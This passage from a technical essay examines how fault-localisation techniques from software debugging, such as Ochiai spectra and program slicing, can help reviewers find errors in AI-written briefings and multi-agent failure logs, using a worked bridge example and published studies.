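| The output matches the expected one | The sampled answer passes some check |

The four counts and the formulas carry over unchanged, but they provide weaker evidence for two reasons. First, a programmer can choose inputs that send the program down different paths, whereas sampled answers vary by chance, and the model may vary trivial details while repeating the important ones. Second, a line of code that runs can change the output, whereas a claim may appear beside another without affecting it. A high score therefore shows only that a claim tends to appear in failing answers.

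Filling in the table is harder too. A coverage tool records exactly whether a line ran, but for text, a person or model must decide whether "the first cars crossed in spring 1934" makes the same claim as "it opened in 1934". Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use a common rule under which two statements match if each implies the other, and they leave that decision to a small language model trained for it. Under a strict reading, the two statements about 1934 don't match, because only the first mentions spring. Each decision changes a count, and a briefing with ten sentences and ten sampled answers needs a hundred decisions.

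### What can supply the verdicts

The oracle has to deliver a pass or fail for every sampled answer. There are at least four candidates.

| Oracle | What it needs beforehand | Cost per sampled answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known reference value, such as 67 years | One lookup | Almost nothing, since a program can compare the figures | Covers a single fact |
| Unit test | Something to run, and a test for it | A short computation | Most prose contains nothing to run |
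| Rubric, a list of points that a good answer must get right | Somebody who establishes the truth of every point | A few minutes for a person, or one call to a model | Writing it can take as long as checking the briefing |
| Judge model, a language model that grades answers | A prompt | One call to a model | Some verdicts are wrong |

Asking a person to judge each sampled answer makes little sense. The annotators Niwa and colleagues hired took three minutes per judgement, so judging ten answers would take half an hour. Checking all ten sentences of the briefing directly would take about the same time and would find every error. A spectrum saves effort only if judging an answer takes far less time than checking a sentence.

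Judge models are cheap enough to run, but they are worst at catching errors that a model repeats in every sampled answer, which is where the reviewer most needs help. One method Tan and colleagues tested asks a model whether its own answer is true. They measured how often it scored a wrong answer below a right one, where guessing achieves 0.5. Depending on the model and the questions, the result was between 0.67 and 0.85 for errors that varied across sampled answers, and between 0.53 and 0.75 for errors that the model repeated every time. A judge from a different model family might do better, for reasons given below.

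The verdict also has to be narrow. If any error makes an answer fail, nearly every long answer fails, and there are few or no passing answers to compare with. Most of the *DealsFlow* reports, for example, needed a correction. Judging each answer on one important figure is more likely to produce both passing and failing answers to compare.

### Ten answers about the bridge

Suppose the reviewer of the Ellin Bridge briefing looks up how long the bridge was in service and finds the answer is 67 years. The reviewer then samples ten answers, and a program passes those that give 67 and fails the rest. A dash means the answer doesn't mention the closing year.

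| Sampled answer | Opened | Closed | Years in service | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 1934 | 1998 | 64 | Fail |
| A3, A4, A5 | 1934 | – | 64 | Fail |
| A6 | 1931 | – | 66 | Fail |
| A7 | 1934 | 1998 | 67 | Pass |
| A8, A9, A10 | 1931 | 1998 | 67 | Pass |

All ten answers also make the other seven claims in the briefing, including the false one about the cables. Ochiai gives these scores:

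| Sentence | Failing answers with it | Passing answers with it | Ochiai | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S7, in service for 64 years (false) | 5 | 0 | 0.913 | 1 |
| S3, opened in 1934 (false) | 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 2 |
| S9, cables beyond repair (false) | 6 | 4 | 0.775 | 3 to 9 |
| S1, S2, S4, S6, S8, S10 (true) | 6 | 4 | 0.775 | 3 to 9 |
| S5, closed in 1998 (true) | 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 10 |

With two checks, the reviewer finds S7 and S3 and misses only S9. The missed-error rate is 33%, the lowest possible with two checks, compared with 80% for random checking.

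This result is less useful than it looks. S7 comes first because the verdict is about S7, and any answer that gives 64 years fails by definition. The reviewer already knew S7 was wrong from looking up the figure, so the only new information is that S3 comes next. That is a modest gain, since a reviewer who notices that 64 is the difference between two dates would check both anyway, and the spectrum only helps them start with the right one.

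The inherited error outranks its root because A7 gives the wrong opening year but the right years of service, which lowers only the root error's score. The model may have recalled the service figure instead of computing it. This is another case of coincidental correctness, and the same problem will recur in other long answers. A reviewer who corrects only the top-ranked sentence would leave 1934 in the briefing, next to a service period that no longer fits it.

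An oracle that needs no lookup would have made things worse. It would check whether the closing year minus the opening year equals the years of service. A1 and A2 pass with their wrong figures, because 1998 − 1934 is 64, but A7 fails despite having the right figure. The check can't run on A3 to A6.

Wrong verdicts distort the ranking a lot in such a small table. If a judge model mistakenly passed A1 and A2, S3 would score 0.612 and the seven sentences that appear in every answer would score 0.632, so S3 would drop from second place to ninth.

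#### The error in every answer

S9 is tied with six true sentences. These seven sentences occupy places 3 to 9, so the reviewer reaches S9 at the sixth check on average. In a random order, the average would be 5.5. The spectrum is therefore slightly worse than a random order for finding S9, the error that most needs a ranking.

This follows from the formula. If F of N answers fail, a claim that appears in all of them has an Ochiai score of √(F/N), whatever its content. Here the score is √0.6, or 0.775. As more answers fail, this score rises and the repeated claims increasingly outrank those that vary between answers. If all ten fail, every claim that appears in all of them gets the maximum score of 1. Op2, which assumes a single fault, does badly even with six failures. It ranks the seven repeated sentences above S7 because A6 fails but does not contain S7.

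More variation wouldn't necessarily help with S9. If the model made the claim about the cables in only three of the failing answers and two of the passing ones, S9 would score 0.548 and drop to ninth place. The condition of the cables has nothing to do with how long the bridge was open, so a verdict on the years of service can't show whether the claim about the cables is wrong. In a program, a failing test can expose any fault that affects the output. But the errors in a factual briefing are often independent of each other, and each independent error needs its own oracle. This seems to be the main obstacle to applying the method to briefings, and better formulas can't remove it.

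#### Claims that an answer leaves out

S5 comes last because four of the failing answers don't mention the closing year, and the table counts those answers as if they had given a different year. This mistake helps here because S5 is true, but it could just as easily make the ranking worse. If the four passing answers had left out the toll, S4 would appear in six failing answers and no passing ones, so it would score 1.00 and come first even though it is true.

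Dropping the answers that don't mention the toll doesn't solve this, because only the six failing answers remain and S4 still scores 1.00. Giving the model a fixed list of points to cover in every sampled answer would probably work better, since omissions would become rare. Programs don't have this problem, because when a statement doesn't run, nobody takes that as disagreement.

### Sampling consistency: a spectrum without verdicts

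The most common way to use repeated answers needs no oracle. It assumes that facts a model has learned will recur across its answers, while invented details will change. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced this approach for long answers. It compares each sentence of the original answer with each sampled answer and averages the results. In the version that worked best, a language model judges whether each sampled answer supports the sentence, scoring 0 for yes and 1 for no. In a spectrum, this score depends only on how many columns contain the claim, and there is no row of passes and fails.

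For the bridge briefing, the scores depend on how the method treats omissions.

| Sentence | Share of answers without the claim | Share of answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| S7 (false) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S3 (false) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| S5 (true) | 0.4 | 0 |
| S9 (false) | 0 | 0 |
| The other six (true) | 0 | 0 |

Counting every answer that lacks the claim ties S3 with S5, because each appears in six of the ten answers. Only the verdicts could separate them. With two checks, the reviewer finds S7 and has an even chance of also finding S3, so the average missed-error rate rises from 33% to 50%. Counting only contradictions returns the rate to 33% without an oracle.

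Disagreement between answers shows that some are wrong, and the verdicts identify which ones. If A1, A2 and A3 gave the main span as 240 metres instead of the briefing's correct figure of 210, three answers in ten would contradict the briefing, and S6 would rank third by consistency. Ochiai would rank it ninth, because the correct span would appear mostly in passing answers. Verdicts matter even more when the model is usually wrong. If nine answers gave 1934 and 64 years while one gave 1931 and 67, S3 would seem fairly safe with a consistency score of 0.1, but its Ochiai score would be 1.00.

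With only ten answers, however, coincidence can also make the verdicts misleading. If three of the passing answers had given the 240-metre span, S6 would score 0.926 and rank first.

#### How well consistency works

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages about people and other Wikipedia subjects, written by GPT-3, then a leading model. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method used 20 sampled answers for each passage. Rankings were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged sentences that are wrong as a reviewer works down the ranking. A random order would score about 73, the same as the error rate. The best version of the method scored 93.4, while the best ranking based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5.

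A ranking is of little use to a reviewer, though, when nearly three in four sentences are wrong. Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, which counted only entirely invented sentences as errors and excluded passages that were invented throughout. The score was 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random order. When they replaced the sampled answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3. Using the real article made almost no difference on the easier test.

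More samples bring diminishing returns. Across whole passages, the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings rose only from 0.76 with 4 samples to 0.78 with 20.

Versions of the method treat omissions differently. The best one counts a sentence as wrong if a sample doesn't mention it. Another version, which scored almost as high at 92.5, uses a model that sorts pairs of texts into "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral", and ignores the neutral score. An omission is a fairly good sign of an invented detail in passages where most sentences are wrong, so this result may not carry over to more accurate answers.

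#### Scoring facts instead of sentences

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to single facts. A language model turns each sentence into triples, such as (Ellin Bridge, opened in, 1934). It then extracts triples from every sampled answer, using the names and relations it found in the original, so that "opened in" and "inaugurated in" don't count as separate facts. The simplest score for a fact is the share of sampled answers whose triples don't include it. A variant skips the second extraction and asks the model whether each sampled answer supports the fact. A sentence gets the score of its worst fact, since one false fact makes the sentence wrong.

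On the GPT-3 passages, the best variant scored 92.5 for whole sentences, slightly below a rerun of SelfCheckGPT at 93.6. For single facts, it scored 93.4 against 86.2. When correcting its mistakes, GPT-4o produced 35.5% more factual sentences with a list of suspect facts than without a list, compared with 10.6% more with a list of suspect sentences.

A second dataset is closer to a reviewer's situation, because only about 22% of its sentences are wrong. The simple count of missing triples did best on it, at 48.5, followed by SelfCheckGPT at 46.9. Both scores are more than double the random score of 21.7, but averaged over the ranking, about half of the reviewer's checks would still be wasted on correct sentences. The count of missing triples had been the weakest variant on the GPT-3 passages, so the best variant evidently depends on the text, and a reviewer has no obvious way to know in advance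 which one to use.

Sampling consistency now also serves as training data. SpanUQ, the probe that scored the parts of the Marie Curie sentence earlier, was trained on it.

### Errors that every sampled answer repeats

Consistency has the same blind spot as the spectrum, but worse. When the method counts omissions, S9 ties for last place with six true sentences, so the reviewer reaches it at the seventh check on average. *SAC3* (2023) makes the general point that agreement among a model's answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to be true.

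To measure how much this matters, Tan and colleagues asked models short science and trivia questions and sampled 15 answers to each. They counted an error as recurring if all 15 matched the model's original wrong answer. They tested semantic entropy, a popular method that groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. When the error varied, the method gave a wrong answer a worse score than a right one 82% to 92% of the time. For recurring errors the figure was between 36% and 54%, which is about chance or worse.

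That result follows largely from the definition. If all the answers mean the same, their entropy is at its minimum and the method has nothing to detect. The results for methods that don't compare answers are more informative. Scores based on word probabilities fell to between 0.46 and 0.63. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, scored highest, at 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of question. They too did better on errors that varied between answers.

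Larger models don't seem to make fewer recurring errors. Across nine models from two families, released in 2024, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of recurring errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this holds for newer models, recurring errors will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, so methods that look for disagreement will find a smaller share of those mistakes.

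Recurrence is partly a matter of degree. A model that makes a false claim 95% of the time has a 60% chance of repeating it in all of ten independent answers, and a 46% chance of repeating it in all of fifteen. More samples can therefore expose some of these errors, but usually through only one dissenting answer among many. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature than Manakul and colleagues (0.5 instead of 1.0). Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as recurring might have varied at the higher setting.

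Using a second model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a recurring error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to another model and trained an additional probe on that model's internal activity. Combining the two probes raised the results for recurring errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

A reviewer without access to any model's internals could draw some of the sampled answers from a different model. In the bridge example, another model might well report that the inspectors recommended repairing the cables, and S9 would no longer look safe. However, the evidence that this helps comes from questions with short answers. In a long briefing, two models may also differ in what they include, which would worsen the problem with omissions.

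### Replaying failed agent systems

No published study appears to have tested Ochiai, or any other spectrum formula, on the sentences of one long answer. SemLoc, by Yang and colleagues, builds a spectrum from rules about meaning, but it does so for programs that come with tests. The closest evidence involving text comes from multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different jobs pass work to one another. When such a system fails a task, somebody has to find the step that caused the failure in a log that can run to tens of thousands of words.

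Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, built a tool called FAMAS to find the step that caused a failure. In one of their examples, a system has to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3 it searches the web with a poor description and gets the wrong results. It repeats essentially the same search at step 21 and ends with a wrong answer. A language model given the log wrongly identified a "file not found" message as the cause, which looked more like an error than the poor search did. When Ge and colleagues ran the task several more times, the failing runs tended to repeat the poor search and the successful ones used a better one.

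FAMAS turns this observation into a procedure:

1. It runs the failed task another 20 times and records whether each run succeeds.
2. A language model splits each log into chunks and rewrites every step as an agent, an action and the resulting state.
3. The model groups steps by the same agent if they mean the same, so that differences in wording don't create separate rows.
4. FAMAS builds a spectrum from the groups and the runs, including the original failure, and ranks the steps in the failed log.

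FAMAS starts from the Kulczynski2 formula and makes four adjustments. A run in which an action occurs f times contributes 0.9^(f − 1) to the count instead of 1, so that routine actions such as planning don't dominate. Two further factors raise the score of actions that make up a large share of their agent's work or appear in most of the runs the agent takes part in. Finally, FAMAS multiplies the result by 1 + log(n)/log(1/0.9), where n is the number of times the action occurs in the failed run.

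This last factor equals 1 for an action that occurs once, 7.6 for one that occurs twice and 11.4 for one that occurs three times. The two factors for the agent's behaviour can together multiply a score by at most 4, so an action that the failed run repeats will usually outrank one that it doesn't.

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs in which three experts marked the responsible agent and step. Most of the logs come from automatically generated systems and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 65 steps. The table shows how often each method ranked the responsible step first without a tie.

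| Method | Generated systems, 126 logs | Hand-built system, 58 logs | All 184 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 23.81% | 41.38% | 29.35% |
| Plain Ochiai on the same spectrum | 19.84% | 25.86% | 21.74% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step with the correct answer | 25.51% | 7.02% | 19.68% |
| Random choice | 19.06% | 4.16% | 14.36% |

FAMAS is clearly the best overall and about twice as good as chance, but it ranks the wrong step first in seven cases out of ten. Finding the responsible agent is easier, and FAMAS did this for 57.6% of the logs, although a prompted GPT-4o that had the correct answer reached 54.6%.

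Almost all the advantage in the overall figures comes from the hand-built system's long logs. On the short logs, which are about as long as a ten-sentence briefing, plain Ochiai beat random choice by less than one percentage point, and GPT-4o did better than FAMAS. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do considerably better at reading the long logs. After all, Yang and colleagues found that on program code, a single prompt containing the test results did as well as their spectrum.

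FAMAS's own adjustments may not work for briefings either. Kulczynski2 found the responsible step in 39 logs without them and 54 with them. Removing only the two adjustments for repeated actions lowered the count from 54 to 43, so those two account for most of the gain. Agents often retry a failed action, but a briefing usually states each fact once, so the repetition factor would be 1 for every sentence.

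Tarantula found the responsible step in only 2.17% of the logs. Ge and colleagues attribute this to tasks that failed on every replay, which left no passing runs to compare with. A question that a model always answers wrongly would cause the same problem.

FAMAS takes about 105 minutes per case on average, 38 for the generated systems and 248 for the hand-built one. Nearly all of this time goes into replaying the tasks and converting the logs, while computing the ranking takes less than a minute. A reviewer could do something else while it runs, and sampling ten briefings would be much faster than replaying an agent that browses the web. Fewer replays also work reasonably well. With 5 instead of 20, FAMAS still found the responsible step in an average of 46 logs.

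### The Delft studies

Three bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology, all from June 2026, tried other ways to define the rows of the spectrum. They used HyperAgent, a system in which agents with fixed roles repair software. Two used only tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests, and the third took part of its data from there. A test suite gives reliable verdicts with little effort, and a briefing has no equivalent. However, all three theses relied on a judge model to identify the step or agent that actually caused a failure.

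*Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) ranked the agent roles. Nearly every role takes part in every run, so a table of yes and no entries gives them all the same score, as it does for S9 and the six true sentences. Nguyen replaced these entries with weights that reflect how active each role was, and tested the weights on five tasks with 20 runs each.

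Counting a role's messages barely broke the ties. In one task with 11 failing runs out of 20, the four top roles scored 0.741, 0.740, 0.730 and 0.722. A role that was equally present in every run would have scored √(11/20), or 0.742. Counting only messages that resembled the final code worked better and ranked the right role first in three of the five tasks. But it never identified the right set of three roles, and more runs didn't reliably improve the results. Five tasks are too few for firm conclusions, and Nguyen suspects that mistakes by the judge model may have been the limiting factor.

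In *Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?*, Schouwenaars (2026) added timing to the rows, so that each one stands for an agent, an action and the part of the run in which the action takes place. The method could not use Who&When, which contains only failing logs, so Schouwenaars collected 342 new logs from three tasks. With each run divided into 39 parts, the top-ranked row recovered 27.8% of the faults, close to the maximum of 31.9% for a single row. Without the division, it recovered 1.4%.

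Narrow time windows helped because the planning agent often made its mistakes in its first or last instruction, and the windows isolate those two moments. They didn't help in the same way with faults spread over the run. Schouwenaars chose the number of windows on the same three tasks used for the test, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A briefing has no obvious equivalent to the first and last instructions, unless a model tends to make its errors in particular places, such as the closing summary.

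Duminică (2026), in *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems*, ranked short sequences of actions instead of single actions. In 186 runs of one task, the most suspicious sequence, with an Ochiai score of 0.79, was a request, a plan, an action and a failed verification. In 27 of 42 failing runs, the judge model identified this sequence as containing the mistake that started the failure. It never did so for randomly chosen sequences of the same length.

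A reviewer could apply this idea to text by ranking combinations of claims. For example, an opening year of 1934 together with 64 years of service appears in five failing answers and no passing ones. This pair scores 0.913, the same as S7 alone, but it also points the reviewer to the root error. Ranking combinations makes the table much larger, since even ten claims form 45 pairs. With only ten sampled answers, some true pairs will also match the failures by chance.

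## Slicing: following what a sentence depends on

The spectrum for the bridge briefing ranks the 64 years of service (S7) above the opening year (S3), although S7 is wrong only because S3 is. Counts of passing and failing answers can't show which of two claims depends on the other. Program slicing uses such dependencies. It starts with a value that looks wrong and collects every statement that could have affected it, so the programmer can ignore the rest of the program.

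Mark Weiser introduced slicing around 1980, after noticing that programmers already debug by working backwards from the place where a failure appears. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) describes it as a way to decompose a program automatically by analysing its data flow and control flow. The programmer chooses a slicing criterion, which is a place in the program and one or more variables that matter there. The slice is a smaller program that gives those variables the same values at that place as the full program does.

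The short program below computes how long a bridge was in service. It counts up to 2026 unless the bridge has a closing year.

```
1  opened = 1934
2  closed = 1998
3  toll = 2
4  end = 2026
5  if closed > 0:
6      end = closed
7  years = end - opened
8  print(toll)
9  print(years)
```

When the criterion is `years` at line 9, two kinds of link lead back from it. In a data dependence, one statement uses a value that another sets, as line 7 uses `opened` from line 1. In a control dependence, one statement determines whether another runs, as line 5 does for line 6. Following both kinds from line 9 gives the backward slice, which contains every line except 3 and 8, which deal with the toll. A forward slice follows the links the other way. The forward slice of line 1 contains lines 1, 7 and 9, the lines that a change to the opening year could affect.

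### Static and dynamic slices

Tip (1994) stresses the difference between static and dynamic slices in *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques*. A static slice comes from the source code alone and includes any statement that might matter in some run. It includes line 4 because `end` would stay at 2026 if `closed` were zero. A dynamic slice covers one run. In the run above, line 6 overwrites the value from line 4, so the dynamic slice excludes line 4.

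Dynamic slices are smaller, but they can miss the fault. Suppose line 5 wrongly reads `closed > 2000`. Line 6 then doesn't run, and the program prints 92. The dynamic slice contains lines 1, 4, 7 and 9, but not line 5, because the error comes from line 6 not running. Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues (2021), in *Locating Faults with Program Slicing*, avoid this with an approximation that keeps the statements in the static slice that ran. This brings back line 5 but also includes a few extra lines.

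They tested this on 369 faulty versions of C programs, nearly all with a single fault, and ranked the statements in each slice by how many links separated them from the failure. They compared this with Kulczynski2, the best of 18 coverage formulas on these programs. They also tried a combination in which the programmer reads the two statements ranked most suspicious by coverage and then switches to the slice.

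| Method | Code read before reaching the fault | Faults found within five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing | 21% | 62% |
| Coverage (Kulczynski2) | 26% | 56% |
| Two statements by coverage, then slicing | 15% | 75% |

Slicing did better than coverage and needed only the failing run. Combining the two did better still, probably because they fail on different bugs.

Soremekun and colleagues also report that coverage beats slicing when a program has several faults, but that result depends on 14 small student programs out of the 88 programs they tested. Each program had about four planted faults. On those 14, a programmer would read 45% of the code with slicing and 17% with Tarantula before reaching the first fault. On the other 74, slicing did slightly better, at 16% against Tarantula's 18%.

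### Slices of a briefing

The counterpart of a program's links in text is a dependency graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A slicing tool can read a program's links from its code, but a person or a language model has to infer the links between claims in a briefing.

The bridge briefing has two arrows, from S3 to S7 and from S5 to S7, because the service period is the closing year minus the opening year. The backward slice of S7 therefore contains S3, S5 and S7. A reviewer who doubts S7 needs to read only three of the ten sentences, and two of those three are false.

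The reviewer may not need to check all three. Suppose they have looked up the service period and found that it should be 67 years. If they then check the opening year and find 1931, adding 67 gives 1998, which agrees with S5. If they instead check the closing year and find it correct, subtracting 67 gives an opening year of about 1931.

The forward slice is useful once the reviewer has found an error. After correcting S3, they follow the arrow to S7 and fix it by subtraction, without opening another source. Checking S3 and S9 is then enough to find all three errors.

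S9, the false claim about the cables, has no arrows in or out, so no slice that starts elsewhere in the briefing will reach it.

A missing arrow does more harm than an unnecessary one. If the graph lacks the arrow from S3 to S7, the backward slice of S7 contains only S5 and S7, so it omits the root error in S3. The reviewer confirms the closing year, changes 64 to 67 and leaves 1934 in the briefing. Working forwards from S3 also fails, because the reviewer corrects the year but leaves the 64. An unnecessary arrow, say from the span in S6 to S7, adds only one needless check.

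A graph for reviewers should therefore err on the side of too many arrows, within limits. If every sentence has an arrow to S7, the slice is the whole briefing. Pronouns could easily cause this. S7 and almost every other sentence need S1 to establish what "it" refers to, but a reviewer can verify the subtraction in S7 without verifying S1.

The graph also shows only what S7 logically depends on, but the model may have recalled the service period instead of computing it. After correcting a root error, the reviewer should recompute the sentences that depend on it instead of assuming they are all wrong.

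### Checking each step under its premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) builds dependency graphs for model-written solutions to maths problems. It defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it.

They tried two ways of finding premises. In the first, a language model reads the question and the solution so far, then lists all the premises of the latest step. In the second, the model checks each earlier step in a separate request, which takes 45 requests for a ten-step solution. The single list was more accurate overall. With separate requests, the model often marked indirect premises as direct. This mistake is harmless for slicing because a slice includes indirect premises anyway.

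Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, the share of true premises that the model finds, because a missed premise causes the same problem as a missing arrow does for the bridge reviewer. With the single list, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the premises, depending on the problem set, and Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98%. One of the smaller models found only about 60% on two of the sets.

Even when recall for each arrow is high, a slice is less likely to reach the root error as the chain gets longer. If a model finds each arrow 95% of the time, and only one path leads back to the root error, a slice reaches an error five arrows away 77% of the time.

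With the premises in place, the method checks each step as follows:

1. A language model checks the step by itself for mathematical mistakes.
2. The model checks whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. The method follows the arrows and marks an inherited error wherever a step passes both checks but rests on a wrong one.

Mukherjee and colleagues call root errors "native errors" and inherited errors "accumulation errors". The table gives the share of steps that two models labelled correctly in wrong solutions to school-level problems.

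| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Root errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Part of the jump in the last column comes from the new method using the arrows to work out which steps inherit an error, whereas a model that reads the whole solution has to identify those steps without them. The labels are still useful to a reviewer, who can correct the original errors first and then recompute the steps that inherit from them.

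The method also raises more false alarms. Llama 3.1 70B wrongly flagged 3% of the correct steps when it saw the whole solution and 11% when it saw only the premises. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on fully correct solutions to competition problems fell from 91% to 51%, so a reviewer would needlessly check about half of the steps.

Better graphs would not have helped much. When Mukherjee and colleagues supplied reference premises in place of the extracted ones, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 56% of the inherited errors correctly, slightly fewer than before. The remaining misses must come mostly from the checking, because if the model judges a root error to be correct, the steps that depend on it won't be labelled as inheriting that error.

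Planted errors were also easier to find than natural ones, just as planted faults had made some methods in software look better than they were. GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65% in solutions with natural errors. A stronger model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels, and reviewers in the human spot check disagreed with 5 of its 71 error labels.

This method would find nothing wrong with the bridge briefing, because S3 has no premises and contains no arithmetic, and S7 follows correctly from S3 and S5. The evidence for a root error is usually on the page in a maths solution, but for a factual briefing the reviewer has to find it in an outside source.

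### Keeping a claim only with what it rests on

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses dependency graphs to remove doubtful claims from an answer automatically. An answer is coherently factual, in the paper's sense, if every claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) illustrates the idea with the proof that √2 is irrational, where the claim "p² is even" is valid only if the answer also keeps the earlier claim "p² = 2q²".

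A language model first splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws the graph. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five other sampled answers. The filter removes every claim whose risk exceeds a threshold, and then every claim that depends on a removed one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues set the threshold using answers that people have marked, which lets them guarantee a chosen error rate.

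In the bridge briefing, some sampled answers give a different opening year, so a strict enough threshold would remove S3. Removing S3 would also remove S7, even if every sampled answer agreed on 64 years. S9 would stay, because the model repeats it every time.

On competition maths problems, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims and left 90% of the answers coherently factual. A reviewer could use the removed fifth as the list of claims to check, but would still miss many errors. Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that 28% of the model's answers contained an error before filtering. If 10% still do afterwards, roughly a third of the flawed answers keep an error among the claims the reviewer doesn't check.

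They also gave the filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. At the strictest setting, 10% of the completed answers contained an error, compared with 26% when the filter had ignored dependencies. So a reviewer who wants the model to repair a briefing should probably delete both the error and the sentences that depend on it.

However, deleting all of them can remove too much. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that a claim may follow from either of two others, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which applies the same graphs to scientific text, repeats the point. Ordinary arrows can't express "either", so such a claim has more than one valid graph. If one of its supports is false, the other may still be enough to support it.

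### How reliable the graphs are

Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs with graphs they drew by hand. Each pair differed by 1.8 edits on average. All ten of GPT-4o's graphs met the method's requirements, but only four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o also struggled with longer answers with many claims, where reviewers most need help.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, ran a much larger test, with 2,417 questions whose correct steps and dependencies are known. Each question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, combines two to four facts. In the easiest condition, the model receives all the steps with their answers and only has to identify which steps depend on which. In the hardest, it receives the question and some source paragraphs, and has to work out the steps as well.

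The first column of figures below is the F1 score for the arrows, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The second is recall alone. A dependency counts as found if any path of arrows connects the two steps, so this column measures what a backward slice would include.

| Model | Arrows only (F1) | Whole graph (recall of dependencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.890 |
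| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.985 | 0.705 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.899 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.797 | 0.344 |

When the models had to build the whole graph, recall fell as the chains grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall dropped from 0.92 on two-step questions to 0.81 on four-step ones, and Llama 3.1 70B's dropped from 0.78 to 0.34.

When a slice misses a dependency, it can leave out the root error. Slices from the best model's graphs would miss 11% of the true dependencies overall and 19% on four-step questions. Slices from the weakest model's graphs would miss 66%. The chains in a long research report could have many more than four steps. But the top two models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

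A reviewer is usually closer to the easy condition, because the briefing already exists and its sentences are the steps. But writers and models both skip steps. If the briefing gave the opening year and the 64 years of service but not the closing year, the model would have to supply that missing claim before it could draw the arrow. The true figure for briefings probably lies between the two columns.

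Liu and colleagues also combined the graph with repeated sampling. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer each step ten times and used agreement among the answers as a confidence score. When the final answer was wrong, the least confident intermediate step was the root error in 70% of cases. This is encouraging, but they used the correct graph, and each question had so few steps that even guessing would often find the root error.

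### A tool for following the arrows

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for people who read reasoning traces, the long working that a model writes before its answer. The tool extracts premises with the single-list method of Mukherjee and colleagues. When the user points at a step, the tool highlights the steps that lead to it (its backward slice) and the steps that follow from it (its forward slice).

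The tool also marks suspected errors. It checks factual steps by searching the web for evidence. For logical steps, a language model translates the step and its premises into formulas, and a solver (a program that decides whether formulas can all be true at once) tests whether the step follows from the premises.

In one session, a mathematics student used ReasonDiag on a 97-step trace that ended in a wrong answer. The student selected the answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In another session, the links showed that the model had first qualified a baseball statistic with "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps without any new evidence.

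Chen and colleagues measured error detection on 13 traces with 2,030 sentences, using GPT-5 throughout. ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences, and 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. If those averages held for a trace with ten errors, a reviewer using ReasonDiag would find eight errors and waste about 18 checks. With the simple prompt, they would find six or seven and waste about nine. ReasonDiag would therefore help the reviewer find one or two more errors but add about nine wasted checks.

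Many of the false alarms come from deliberate choices. The solver rejects a step for any unstated assumption, and the tool flags a fact whenever its sources conflict or it finds none. Whether these false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

Sixteen users rated the tool highly, with an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. However, the study had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors the users missed. Some users found the display hard to read when many links crossed, which would happen often in a long document with dense dependencies.

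### Combining slices with a spectrum

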